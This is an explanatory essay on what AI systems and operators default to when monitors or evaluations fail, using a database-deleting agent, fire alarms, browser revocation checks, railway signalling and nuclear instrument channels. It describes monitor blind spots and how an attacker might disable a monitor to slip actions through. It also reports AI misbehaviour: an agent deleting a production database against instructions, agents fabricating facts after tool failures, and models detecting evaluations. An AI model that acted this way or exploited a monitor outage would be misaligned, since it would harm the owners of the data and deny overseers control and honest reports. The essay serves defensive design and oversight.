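# Conservative operating defaults when AI monitoring or evaluation tools are unavailable

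## Monitors, evaluations and the ways they become unavailable

An operating default is a rule, set in advance, for what a system may do when an instrument that watches or tests it is unavailable. Nuclear plants, railways, airlines and armed forces have such rules. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) need them too, because AI systems now act on their own and other software often checks them.

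Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a language model that can use tools to carry out a task in several steps) to tidy its live customer database while orders keep arriving. The agent proposes a command that will delete every account it has classed as a duplicate. Before any such command runs, a second program reads it and returns a verdict of allow or block. This time, no verdict has come back after thirty seconds, though the command is ready to run and nobody has found anything wrong with it.

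*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts database management among the jobs that agents already do, and mentions that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database (one in real use) against its instructions. Such damage may be permanent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes deleting or overwriting data as irreversible.

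The program that reads the commands is a monitor, meaning an instrument, program or person that watches a system while it runs and can raise an alarm or block an action. The company presumably also evaluated the agent beforehand, perhaps on a copy of the database with invented customers. An evaluation is a test, made before or between periods of use, of what a system can do or tends to do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" more broadly for any measurement of an AI system after release, including evaluation. It helps to keep the two apart because a monitor can become unavailable between one command and the next, whereas people usually notice a missing evaluation while they are still deciding whether to release a system or widen its use.

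Neither evaluation nor monitoring makes up for the lack of the other. Rao and colleagues point out that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. An AI system may also behave differently on two occasions when given the same input. A clean record in tests with the invented customers is useful evidence, but it does not show how the system is behaving while the monitor is unresponsive.

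If no verdict has come after thirty seconds, the software around the agent either refuses the command, which is called failing closed, or runs it, which is called failing open. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, denies an action when the server that should review it returns no verdict. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open more widely, as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than it could have chosen. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the machine that should get it. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start broadcasting to every machine, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps the service running and support costs down, and warns that they may give administrators a false sense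 of security.

Failing closed is not yet a complete instruction for the database, because whether refusing an action is safe depends on the state the refusal leaves everything else in. If the deletion is the third of five linked changes, refusing it after two have gone through could leave orders attached to half-merged accounts, so failing closed has to mean rolling back the whole transaction. The agent may not know how many of the changes have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts in which a server has begun or finished an action before the reply is lost. A lost reply from the database may therefore hide a deletion that went ahead, whereas a lost verdict from the monitor changes nothing in the database. Stopping can also be unsafe for robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot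 safety, observes that a robot that stops dead while balancing or carrying a load can be more dangerous than one that keeps moving.

### An alarm and the loss of an alarm

The National Fire Protection Association's fact sheet *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics* distinguishes an "alarm" condition from a "trouble" condition. An alarm condition is an immediate threat to life, property or mission, such as smoke at a detector. A trouble condition is a fault in the alarm system itself, such as a break in the circuit that connects the detectors. People evacuate when there is an alarm, but a broken circuit is no reason to think that anything is burning, and evacuating for every loose wire would soon teach people to ignore alarms. It would also be a mistake to carry on as though the detectors had found no smoke, since they may be disconnected.

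Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 database commands the agent proposes would do serious damage, and that the monitor misses 1 of those 10 and mistakenly blocks 45 of the 990 harmless ones.

| What the monitor returns | Commands in this group | Damaging ones among them | Chance that a given command is damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 54 | 9 | 1 in 6 |
| Allow | 946 | 1 | about 1 in 950 |
| Nothing, because it is down | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |

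When the monitor is down, the operator can estimate the danger only from the rate that held before any checking. Treating the missing verdict as a block overstates that danger by a factor of about seventeen, and treating it as an approval understates it by a factor of more than nine. Neither the rule for alarms nor the routine for when the monitor raises no alarm therefore fits an outage.

The last row assumes that the monitor's failures are unrelated to what it is checking, which may be false. A fire can burn through the cable that would have reported it. Long commands may be more likely both to do damage and to time out in review. If 5 of the 10 damaging commands and 99 of the 990 harmless ones cause a timeout, then 5 of the 104 timeouts, or nearly 1 in 20, involve a damaging command. Someone who can crash the monitor on purpose would raise that share further. A missing alarm is therefore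 no evidence either way only if the monitor's failure is unrelated to the danger, which an operator would struggle to check during an outage.

### Four kinds of unavailability

The stalled monitor is a declared outage, meaning the operator can see that the instrument isn't working. A familiar example is a fire panel with its trouble light on. In an AI system, the outage may be a timeout, an error message or a check that someone has switched off for maintenance. This is the easiest kind of outage to write a rule for, since software can detect it and apply the default immediately.

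In a silent failure, the instrument appears to work but no longer detects what it should. For example, decorators may put a plastic cover over a smoke detector and forget to remove it, while the panel still shows a normal state. In the database case, an update might cut long commands short before they reach the monitor, which then returns "allow" after processing only the harmless first half. Or the monitor might look up the accounts in an out-of-date copy of the database and clear the deletion. The operator believes that the "about 1 in 950" row applies, but the true figure may be nearer 1 in 100. Most of the ways a monitor can break down are silent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interruption of the service and an overload of alerts, and of these only the interruption is likely to be obvious.

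A monitor that is itself a language model may fail silently in another way. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that, after a tool fails, state facts that no successful tool output supports, or misread the error message and build on the misreading. Those agents were doing tasks, not reviewing other agents' work, but it is fairly natural to infer that a reviewing model could return a confident "allow" without evidence when its lookup tool fails. Under the supervising prompt in the same paper, fabricated data is the worst outcome and an honest report that the data were unavailable is a good answer. A model that follows such an instruction reports the outage, so the failure is no longer silent.

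Alarm companies get a similar result more simply. Some premises send their monitoring station a test signal every day, and operators treat a missed test as a trouble signal, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Supervision, Supervising, Surpervised*. These checks detect a dead line but would miss the covered smoke detector. Finding that kind of failure takes deliberate testing.

An AI evaluation can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability, even if it still works well for weaker models. Suppose a developer sets 50 problems in breaking into computer systems, and the model solves all 50. If the problems are a fair sample of their kind, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate on that kind is at least 94 per cent, because a model with a lower rate would solve 50 in a row less than about one time in twenty. But the developer can't tell from the score how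 well the model would do on harder problems. If the developer's rule is to restrict any model above a certain level of skill, and that level lies beyond the hardest problem in the set, a perfect score isn't enough to decide whether the rule applies.

An evaluation can also give a result that is within its scale but that nobody can safely rely on, because the model may be reacting to the test. Drivers brake for a speed camera they can see, so even an accurate record of their speed there is a poor guide to how they drive a mile further on. Rao and colleagues report that models have in some instances detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. This is only a suspicion, but it is enough to undermine conclusions about ordinary use drawn from the test. The database agent's good behaviour with the invented customers would be weaker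 evidence if something in the data, such as a thousand people sharing one postcode, marked the exercise as a test. Harder problems would fix an evaluation that has run off its scale, but they would not fix one that the model may have recognised.

A timeout can trigger a default automatically. For the other three kinds of unavailability, a person or a further test has to establish that the reading is effectively missing, so a rule that covers only timeouts won't trigger the default in those cases.

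### Who decides when there is no rule

A company that has set no operating default still has one, because something always happens when a verdict fails to arrive. Often the default is a line of error-handling code. For example, a programmer connecting the agent to the monitor may have found that an unreliable network kept delaying the work, and set the software to continue whenever the monitor raised an error. That was sensible at the time, but months later the same line determines whether the agent deletes the accounts, and the people responsible for the database may not know it exists.

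The 2025 list of leading software risks from OWASP, a project on application security, includes the mishandling of exceptional conditions. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* explains this as a failure to prevent an unusual situation, notice it, or respond to it properly. MITRE places failing open in this category. MITRE also notes in its entry on failing open that developers rarely report design flaws in public because they are difficult to fix, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

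The decision can also fall to whoever is on shift, if the software asks that person whether to run a command while the monitor is down. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this safeguard. It reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where the agent asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, Anthropic swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent once a tester had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated alternative, the testers had no data of their own at risk, and no monitor had broken down. A person who has just heard about an outage may well look harder. Still, a decision made in the middle of other work,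 with a queue building up, is a weak substitute for one made calmly in advance. Mistakes can also be serious, since the same article rates deleting rows from a production database at 7 on a ten-point scale of harm.

Writing the rule down forces people to settle details they would otherwise leave open. For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for specifying the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the matter. It also calls for specifying how the monitor itself should behave when it fails. For the database, the rule might be that if no verdict arrives within ten seconds, the software rolls back the open transaction, limits the agent to reading, and messages the on-call engineer, and that only the engineer's team may restore write access.

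Security standards already require organisations to make a choice of this kind, but give them wide freedom in what they choose. NIST's control AU-5 covers failures of audit logging, the record of who did what on a computer system. Its text, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, has each organisation specify whom to alert, how quickly, and what further actions to take. A stricter version, which appears in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires the organisation to choose full shutdown, partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless it has another way of keeping the log. Under the basic control, according to the guidance on Open Security Architecture, an organisation may decide to do nothing beyond sending the alert, so it can comply while running without a log if it has made that decision.

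## Why missing information is treated as a reason for caution

If a security standard allows a company to send an alert and carry on, the company needs some other reason to hold its system back when a monitor goes down. The usual argument has four steps:

1. The monitor was preventing some of the harm that the system would otherwise do.
2. Without the monitor, each hour of running therefore carries more expected harm.
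3. The worst of that harm is larger, and harder to undo, than the cost of waiting.
4. So the system should do less until the monitor returns.

The argument holds even if the outage isn't a sign of danger. The database agent may propose no more bad commands than usual, but more of them will get through during the outage.

### How much the monitor was preventing

Suppose harmful events arise at a rate of h per hour and cost L dollars each on average, and the monitor stops a fraction d of them. The expected loss is h(1 − d)L per hour while the monitor works and hL per hour while it doesn't. Losing the monitor therefore multiplies the expected loss by 1/(1 − d). This factor is 10 for a monitor that stops 90 per cent of harmful events and 100 for one that stops 99 per cent. A company with an excellent monitor has probably also given its system more dangerous work because of it, which raises h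 or L.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to d for simulated robots. A separate software layer between the controlling agent and the robot's actions could refuse an action or interrupt one already under way. When conditions drifted during a task, the robot carried on unsafely every time without this layer and 22.2 per cent of the time with it, so losing the layer would multiply unsafe continuation by about 4.5. Rival designs that checked actions only before they began detected none of these violations in progress. The researchers were testing their own design in simulation, so the figure may not carry over to real robots.

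Most real systems have more than one safeguard, so the monitor's detection rate alone doesn't show what its loss would do. Suppose the database also has a permissions check that would stop 8 in 10 damaging commands by itself. If the two safeguards fail independently, together they let through 1 damaging command in 50, and losing the monitor raises this to 1 in 5, still a tenfold rise. But if the permissions check stops only commands that the monitor would have stopped anyway, together they let through 1 in 10, and losing the monitor doubles that. The company can find out which case applies by testing the permissions check alone on a copy of the database.

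### How long an outage must last before stopping pays

Stopping has costs too. Let b be the benefit of running the system for an hour, and S the one-off cost of stopping it, including abandoned work and the restart. Over an outage of T hours, carrying on earns bT and loses hLT on average, while stopping loses S. Stopping is better when

T > S / (hL − b),

provided that hL is larger than b. If it isn't, an unmonitored hour is still worth having on average, and no outage is long enough to justify a stop.

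Suppose a system earns $200 an hour, causes a harmful event costing $1 million once in every 1,000 hours, and costs a fixed $2,400 to stop. Without monitoring, the expected harm is $1,000 an hour, so running the system loses a net $800 an hour, and stopping it saves money if the outage lasts more than three hours. A monitor that prevents 90 per cent of harmful events reduces the expected harm to $100 an hour, which is less than the system earns and is why the company runs it.

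These three hours are not a grace period. The formula compares stopping at once with running throughout, and an operator who runs for three hours and then stops will have paid $2,400 in expected net losses and another $2,400 for the stop. An operator who learns at the start that the repair will take all day should stop immediately. If nobody knows how long the repair will take, running for three hours and then stopping does at least guarantee that the expected cost is never more than double what perfect foresight would have achieved. (Nuclear regulators set their time limits by the added risk of an accident instead of by a balance of dollars.)

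The hardest number to estimate is h. If an event happens once in 1,000 hours, a company with three months of continuous records would expect to have seen it about twice, which is too few times to rule out a true rate several times higher or lower. The next table shows what happens if the estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| Harmful events per hour (h) | Expected loss per hour, monitor working | Expected loss per hour, monitor down | Stopping pays if the outage exceeds |
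|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $10 | $100 | No length of outage |
| 0.001 | $100 | $1,000 | 3 hours |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $10,000 | About 15 minutes |

An operator who thought the three rates equally likely would need to use their average, 0.0037, rather than the middle rate, because expected loss is proportional to h. Most of that average comes from the highest rate. Being unsure by a factor of ten in both directions therefore cuts the break-even time for stopping from three hours to about 41 minutes, which is one clear sense in which ignorance is a reason for caution.

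This argument has a limit. At the highest rate, the system loses $800 an hour even while the monitor works, so the company shouldn't be running it at all. The same is true at the average rate. If the company is right that normal running is worthwhile, h must be below 0.002, and at that rate stopping pays only if the outage lasts more than 80 minutes. On these figures, anyone who wants the system to stop for a ten-minute outage must either rely on something the formula leaves out or admit that the system is too dangerous to run even with its monitor.

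Running everything more slowly is not worthwhile under the formula either. At half speed, with half the harm and half the benefit, the company still loses $400 an hour. Doing less helps if the company drops the tasks that account for most of the harm, or if the slower pace leaves time for another check.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

An average such as L can hide the events that matter most. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful events cost $10,000 and the other costs $99 million. The average is close to $1 million, but after 50 harmful events a company still has a 60 per cent chance of never having had a $99 million one. A company with no such event on record would estimate L at $10,000 and the expected loss at $10 an hour, and would conclude that it should never stop for an outage. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, warn that expected performance is a weak guide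 in high-stakes operations because rare conditions can dominate the cost to society.

The economists Grant and Quiggin made a related argument in 2013, which *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) restates. They compare an option whose consequences are well understood with one that depends heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. In the restated version, the cautious option is preferable if its advantage in the unforeseen cases, multiplied by the weight those cases deserve, exceeds its disadvantage in the foreseen ones.

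This is a reason to stop the agent during a monitoring outage only if the monitor could have caught problems no one had planned for. An engineer watching the agent's commands might notice such problems. A program that compares each command with a list of known bad patterns wouldn't, so losing it doesn't make the company more vulnerable to them.

A better argument for waiting comes from the economics of irreversible decisions. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a redwood forest and felling it when the authorities don't yet know what either is worth. They can fell a preserved forest later but can't restore a felled one, so it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of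 what a decision-maker learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to Fisher, this value exists when costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

A stalled database deletion usually meets all of these conditions, and the information may arrive within the hour. In the earlier table, 1 proposed command in 100 is damaging. If a harmless command is worth $50 and a damaging one costs $4,000, running a command unchecked is worth $9.50 on average, so a company that could only run it now or drop it would run it. Waiting for the verdict is worth $43.25, because the monitor will catch nine-tenths of the damage. The company should wait unless the delay costs more than about $34 a command. The break-even formula leaves this out because it counts work not done during an outage as lost, when the system can often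 catch up afterwards.

Some AI developers want more caution than this. *SIGMA* (2026) contains a model specification (a document that sets out how an AI model should behave) under which, when the consequences may be irreversible, the model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance. The justification is that people can usually revisit a missed opportunity, but not a catastrophic error. In the deletion example, waiting also has the better expected outcome, so even someone who isn't averse to risk can favour it.

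Permanence alone, however, is not enough reason for caution. Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way, and that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. Similarly, an agent that deletes a temporary file does something irreversible but trivial. Sunstein also notes that both options may involve irreversible losses, as when a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels relies more on nuclear power. If a hospital holds back a drug order because the checking program is down, the patient may suffer harm as permanent as the wrong drug would have caused. Somebody then has to compare the two losses, because the value of waiting for information doesn't settle the decision.

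### The precautionary principle and the harm of stopping

The long-running dispute over the precautionary principle in environmental law concerns the same question. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A fail-closed rule is closer to Wingspread because it forbids the action until the monitor has cleared it.

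*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) accepts weak versions of the principle but rejects strong ones because they give no guidance, not because they are too cautious. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option, including inaction, and "leads in no direction at all". Sunstein argues that people think the principle guides them because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. For example, someone who writes an operating default in the week after an agent has wiped a database will be thinking about deletions, and probably not about customers whose orders the default would delay.

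Stopping when a monitoring tool fails can itself be disruptive, as an outage at Cloudflare shows. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, and it uses a machine-learning classifier to decide which visitors are bots. On 18 November 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), an automatic update gave the classifier a configuration file that the software couldn't read. The classifier failed, and Cloudflare's network dropped traffic that it should have carried, so visitors got error pages even though nobody had attacked the websites. The serious disruption lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare concluded that it should have let the traffic through with a rough default classification.

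Sunstein's criticism defeats "when in doubt, stop" as a universal rule, but it is much weaker against the expected-loss comparison, which already counts the costs of stopping. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he proposes balancing costs against benefits instead. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he also defends extra precautions against irreversible harms and catastrophic harms. He largely approves of the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle, which calls for precautions that are proportionate and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

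The criticism is also weaker when the precaution is short. A ban on a crop may last for decades, whereas a database agent can regain write access as soon as the monitor recovers. This advantage disappears when nobody knows how to restore the missing tool, which can happen with evaluations of advanced AI models. The one-time disruption of stopping then matters very little compared with the years of benefit and harm that follow, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether hL exceeds b.

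### When somebody causes the outage

An attacker may disable a monitor to get something past it. Web browsers have had to deal with this problem for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if someone steals the matching secret key. A browser can check with the issuer's server whether a certificate has been revoked, but its designers must decide what it should do if the server doesn't respond.

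ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome, reports that all browsers failed open at the time and explains why this made the check useless. To exploit a stolen key, a thief normally has to intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. The thief can then also block the browser's request to the issuer, and the browser accepts the revoked certificate. An earlier ImperialViolet post (2012) compares such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they may work 99 per cent of the time but fail during an attack.

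Even a small chance of sabotage could justify stopping the system well before the 80 minutes found earlier. In the example where a stop costs $2,400, suppose that an attacker who silences the monitor can do $1 million of damage if the system keeps running. If attackers cause more than about 1 in 400 outages, stopping every time is cheaper than failing open, even when the outages last only a few minutes.

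But failing closed gives an attacker a way to shut the service down. ImperialViolet predicted that if browsers rejected every certificate whose status they couldn't check, attackers would target the issuers' servers, because disabling one would take down many websites. Failing closed would also cause problems without an attack. For example, hotel Wi-Fi login pages often need a certificate while blocking access to the server that could confirm it.

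Which risk is worse depends on how much an attacker can achieve with each. Someone attacking the database would have to force more than 400 stops to do as much damage as one successful deletion, and the company would presumably notice. An attacker who took down a certificate server might do that much damage in a single afternoon, because so many businesses rely on it.

Browser makers and certificate issuers have since made the dilemma less important by relying less on live answers. Chrome began sending its users a daily list of important revocations in advance. Let's Encrypt, a certificate issuer, scheduled its status servers to close on 6 August 2025. *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* (Help Net Security, January 2026) reported that the issuer was offering optional certificates that expire after 160 hours. A thief who steals the key to one of these can use it for less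 than a week, and can't extend that time by blocking messages. The default is still to refuse once the certificate expires, but the website's owner has days to fix a failed renewal before visitors are affected. A company could similarly grant an AI agent write access for an hour at a time.

### Why the rule should exist before the outage

The person on duty will tend to learn the wrong lesson from experience. At one harmful event per 1,000 hours, an engineer who keeps the agent running through a three-hour outage will see nothing go wrong 99.7 per cent of the time. Even after a hundred such outages, there is a 74 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong. The engineer could fairly claim a good record, though each of those decisions was at best break-even. If the engineer stops the agent instead, everyone can see the lost work, but no one can point to an accident that stopping prevented.

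Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, similarly argues that politicians may put off precautions without justification when they would bear the burden now and the benefits lie far in the future. Competition, notably among AI developers, adds to this pressure. People who write a rule before an outage can at least weigh the delays that caution causes against the less visible accidents it might prevent. The rule should be clear enough to leave little room for argument during the outage. Dai and colleagues would give an AI system more autonomy only once its signals, responses and lines of authority are settled in this way.

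Nobody can foresee every outage, so a rigid rule may block the repair. In the November failure, Cloudflare's own security controls kept engineers from tools they needed. Some customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare bot check that had also gone down. The company responded by arranging exceptions in advance. By spring 2026, it had built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people had practised for such an emergency in a single drill. This addresses the problem fairly well, because an engineer who uses a rehearsed override is still following a plan made calmly.

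Frequent stops raise a harder problem because they encourage people to bypass the check. If the monitor is down for 1 hour in every 100 and the agent stops each time, annoyed staff may switch the monitor off. If they do so for just one of the other 99 hours, the expected harm is almost the same as if the system had failed open, and the company has also lost the agent's work during the outage. Similarly, if a browser shows an error page that users can't bypass whenever a status server is slow, an impatient user may turn off the check for every website. The sensible remedy is usually a more reliable monitor or a rule that stops fewer kinds of action. Until then, a strict default may make the system less safe than a looser one that people follow.

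### When failing open is right

Many office doors require a badge to enter but not to leave. If the badge reader fails, strangers can't get in, but everyone inside can still get out. Designers let the exit fail open because trapping people in a burning building would be far worse than letting someone leave without a record.

Failing open is generally right when proceeding without the check would do less expected harm than refusing, over the likely length of the outage and allowing for the chance that somebody caused it deliberately. The case is strongest when refusing would endanger people or cut off something they depend on, and when any damage from proceeding would be small, easy to repair, or likely to be caught by another safeguard. Attackers should also gain little by disabling the check. The operator has to know that the check is down and limit how long the system may run without it,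 or unchecked operation can become normal.

How much protection a check provides when it fails open, meaning that it accepts the program if the status server can't be reached, depends on the attacker's position. ImperialViolet gives the example of a computer checking the signature on a program that arrived by email. Anyone can send an email, but few senders can also block the victim's connection to the status server, so the check still makes the attack much harder for most of them. The same default is useless against the fake Wi-Fi access point.

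Cloudflare's bot classifier meets the conditions for a different reason. For most websites, a couple of hours of extra bots is a nuisance, but losing all their visitors is serious. Under the procedures Cloudflare described in 2026, the software first falls back on the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and the bot classifier fails open. An old configuration is a good substitute because bots probably look much the same today as they did yesterday. The database monitor has no such fallback because its earlier verdicts were about different commands.

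A single system may need both defaults, as the office door does. If a customer asks the database agent for a delivery date while the monitor is down, the agent can reasonably answer, because a wrong answer does little harm and a refusal is annoying. It shouldn't give out a customer's home address, because nobody can take the address back once the wrong person has it.

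## Stopping, slowing or continuing by other means

An operating default has to leave the system in some condition until the lost tool is available again. A safe state is a condition that the system can reach and hold, and in which the remaining risk is acceptable without that tool. US rail signalling regulations, published online by the government as eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*, define the term more strictly, as a state that cannot cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment when the system fails. Few states meet this definition if it is taken literally. A train stopped on a main line, for example, can still be hit by another train, so it is safe only while the signals behind it are red.

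Stopping is the most familiar way to reach a safe state. Operators also slow the system down, leave more room for error, do the lost instrument's job by other means, or set the remaining instruments to trigger more readily.

### Stopping when the power fails

Railway engineers wire signals so that a loss of current turns them red. On a typical stretch of track, a small current runs along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay in the position that permits a green signal. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert most of the current from the relay, which switches the signal to red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a flat battery also cuts off the relay's current, so the signal turns red without anyone diagnosing the fault.

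US regulations call this the closed circuit principle and require it for nearly every control circuit that affects the safety of trains. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Signal control circuits; requirements*, a signal must give its most restrictive indication when a train occupies the stretch of track, a switch is wrongly set, or the control circuit loses power. The driver sees the same red light in all three cases, whereas a fire panel has a separate light for faults. Treating a fault as a train overstates the danger, but a needless stop usually causes a delay of some minutes, which is less serious than the deaths that may result from missing a train.

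The same principle applies to signal lamps. A burnt-out bulb must not make a signal look more permissive than intended, and US railways may not use a single white light as a signal. On early railways a white light meant "clear", so if the red lens fell out of a stop signal, drivers saw a signal to proceed.

This protection works only for faults that interrupt the current. Rust, sand or grease on the rails can insulate the wheels, so that current keeps reaching the relay and the signal may stay green with a train standing beyond it. eCFR excuses a railway when this happens, but requires other precautions where the railway knows of such conditions.

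### Making the remaining instruments quicker to act

Stopping everything at each fault is a poor choice where needless stops are expensive or hazardous. Nuclear plants therefore use several instrument channels and require more than one to signal a problem before acting. In the standard operating rules for reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, three channels monitor conditions such as cooling water pressure, and emergency equipment starts when two of them signal for it. If one channel fails, operators have an hour to put it in the "tripped" position, which has the same effect as a constant signal to start the equipment. The rules appear in *Provide applicable Required Action when more than one instrumentation channel is inoperable* (1998), an amendment proposed by the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), a joint body of US reactor owners.

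With one vote already cast, either of the two working channels can start the equipment on its own. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 100 real emergencies and reacts wrongly to 1 in 100 harmless disturbances, and that the channels err independently.

| State of the three channels | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of starting needlessly in a harmless disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| All working, two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |
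| One failed and silent, both others must agree | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One failed and tripped, either of the others is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |

If the operators left the failed channel silent, the system would be about 67 times as likely to miss an emergency as it was with all three channels. Tripping the channel makes a miss a third as likely as before the failure, but makes false starts about 67 times as likely. Tripping is a good choice if a false start does little damage and somebody will soon repair the channel, but a bad one if false starts are so disruptive that staff begin to distrust the system. The figures in the table hold only if the channels fail independently. If a technician has calibrated all of them against the same faulty gauge, neither arrangement helps much.

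A fourth channel makes the choice easier. The reactor shutdown system has four channels, and again two must agree. When one fails, operators may trip it or leave it out of the vote, which gives the two-out-of-three arrangement in the table's first row. Either way, they can continue indefinitely. If a second channel fails, they must trip one and leave the other out, so that either working channel can shut the reactor down. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can still do its job after a fault, and the spare channel makes this one fail-operational. It also keeps one faulty instrument from shutting down the reactor by mistake.

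Tripping a channel can also forbid a single kind of action. At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a monitor with two channels checks for dangerous local power levels as operators withdraw control rods, which absorb neutrons and limit the reaction. According to PBAPS's *Control Rod Block Instrumentation*, either channel can block a withdrawal, and the monitor also issues a block when it detects a serious fault of its own. If one channel stays broken past its deadline, or both fail, operators trip a channel. This prevents them from withdrawing any rod, but the reactor can keep running and they can still insert rods to reduce its power.

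### Slowing to what the driver can see

If a power failure turns all of a railway's signals red, the trains on the line still have to be cleared. Where signals can't show whether the track ahead is clear, US railways often move trains at restricted speed, which federal rules define as a speed that lets the train stop within half the range of vision and never exceeds 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). The driver watches the track instead of relying on the signals, and the train moves slowly enough for this to be adequate. The stopping distance is limited to half the range of vision because another train may be approaching under the same rule, and both need room to stop.

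Suppose a driver can see 400 metres ahead, takes 3 seconds to react, and has brakes that slow the train by 0.5 metres per second every second. The train must stop within 200 metres. At a speed of v metres per second, it covers 3v metres before the brakes take hold and v²/(2 × 0.5), or v², metres while braking. The highest speed allowed therefore satisfies

v² + 3v = 200,

which gives v = 12.7 metres per second, or about 46 km/h. The cap then reduces this to 32 km/h. In poorer visibility, the cap has no effect and the stopping rule sets the speed.

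| Range of vision | Highest speed that allows a stop in half that distance | Highest speed after the 32 km/h cap |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 46 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 200 m | 31 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 100 m | 21 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 50 m | 13 km/h | 13 km/h |

A train driver who can see 100 metres ahead but travels at 32 km/h regardless of visibility needs about 107 metres to stop, so the train will hit any stationary wagon that comes into view.

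Crews appear to make this mistake. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026), from the US rail safety regulator, lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which trains seem to have broken the restricted-speed rules. In five of them, the train was moving at 20 miles per hour or less when it hit. The regulator found that some crews relied on positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if it is about to exceed a speed limit or pass a point where it must stop. Its restricted mode typically enforces the 20-mile-per-hour cap, but it can't detect standing equipment or a wrongly set switch, or account for how far the driver can see. The findings are preliminary, and the regulator names other causes, including distraction. Still, a fallback that combines a judgement with a numerical limit is vulnerable if a machine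 enforces only the limit.

Positive train control (PTC) sometimes fails too. If it fails during a trip, eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* limits the train's speed according to what other protection remains. In the table below, block signals are trackside lights used to keep trains on separate stretches of track. Cab signals show the same information inside the locomotive, and automatic train control applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast.

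| Protection remaining | Highest speed (miles per hour) |
|---|---|
| No block signals | 40, or 30 with cargo that is poisonous to inhale |
| Block signals | 59 for passenger trains, 49 for freight, 40 with cargo that is poisonous to inhale |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 |

The limits follow the expected-loss argument. A train with more surviving safeguards may go faster, and one carrying cargo that could poison a town must usually go slower. The 59-mile-per-hour limit is lower than the 79 miles per hour that the general signalling rules allow passenger trains on lines that have block signals and don't need positive train control. One plausible reason is that crews who normally have an automatic backstop are less practised at working without one.

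An older rule, for failures of cab signals and automatic brakes, lets the train regain speed in stages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions imposed when device fails and/or is cut*, a train on a line without block signals first proceeds at restricted speed until the crew can report the failure. It then continues at restricted speed to a place where the railway can set up an "absolute block", a stretch ahead that no other train may occupy. Because the block replaces the lost protection, a passenger train may then run at 59 miles per hour and a freight train at 49. A rule for the trainsets of a planned Texas high-speed line, reproduced by FindLaw, is stricter and keeps a train at restricted speed for as long as it has no absolute block.

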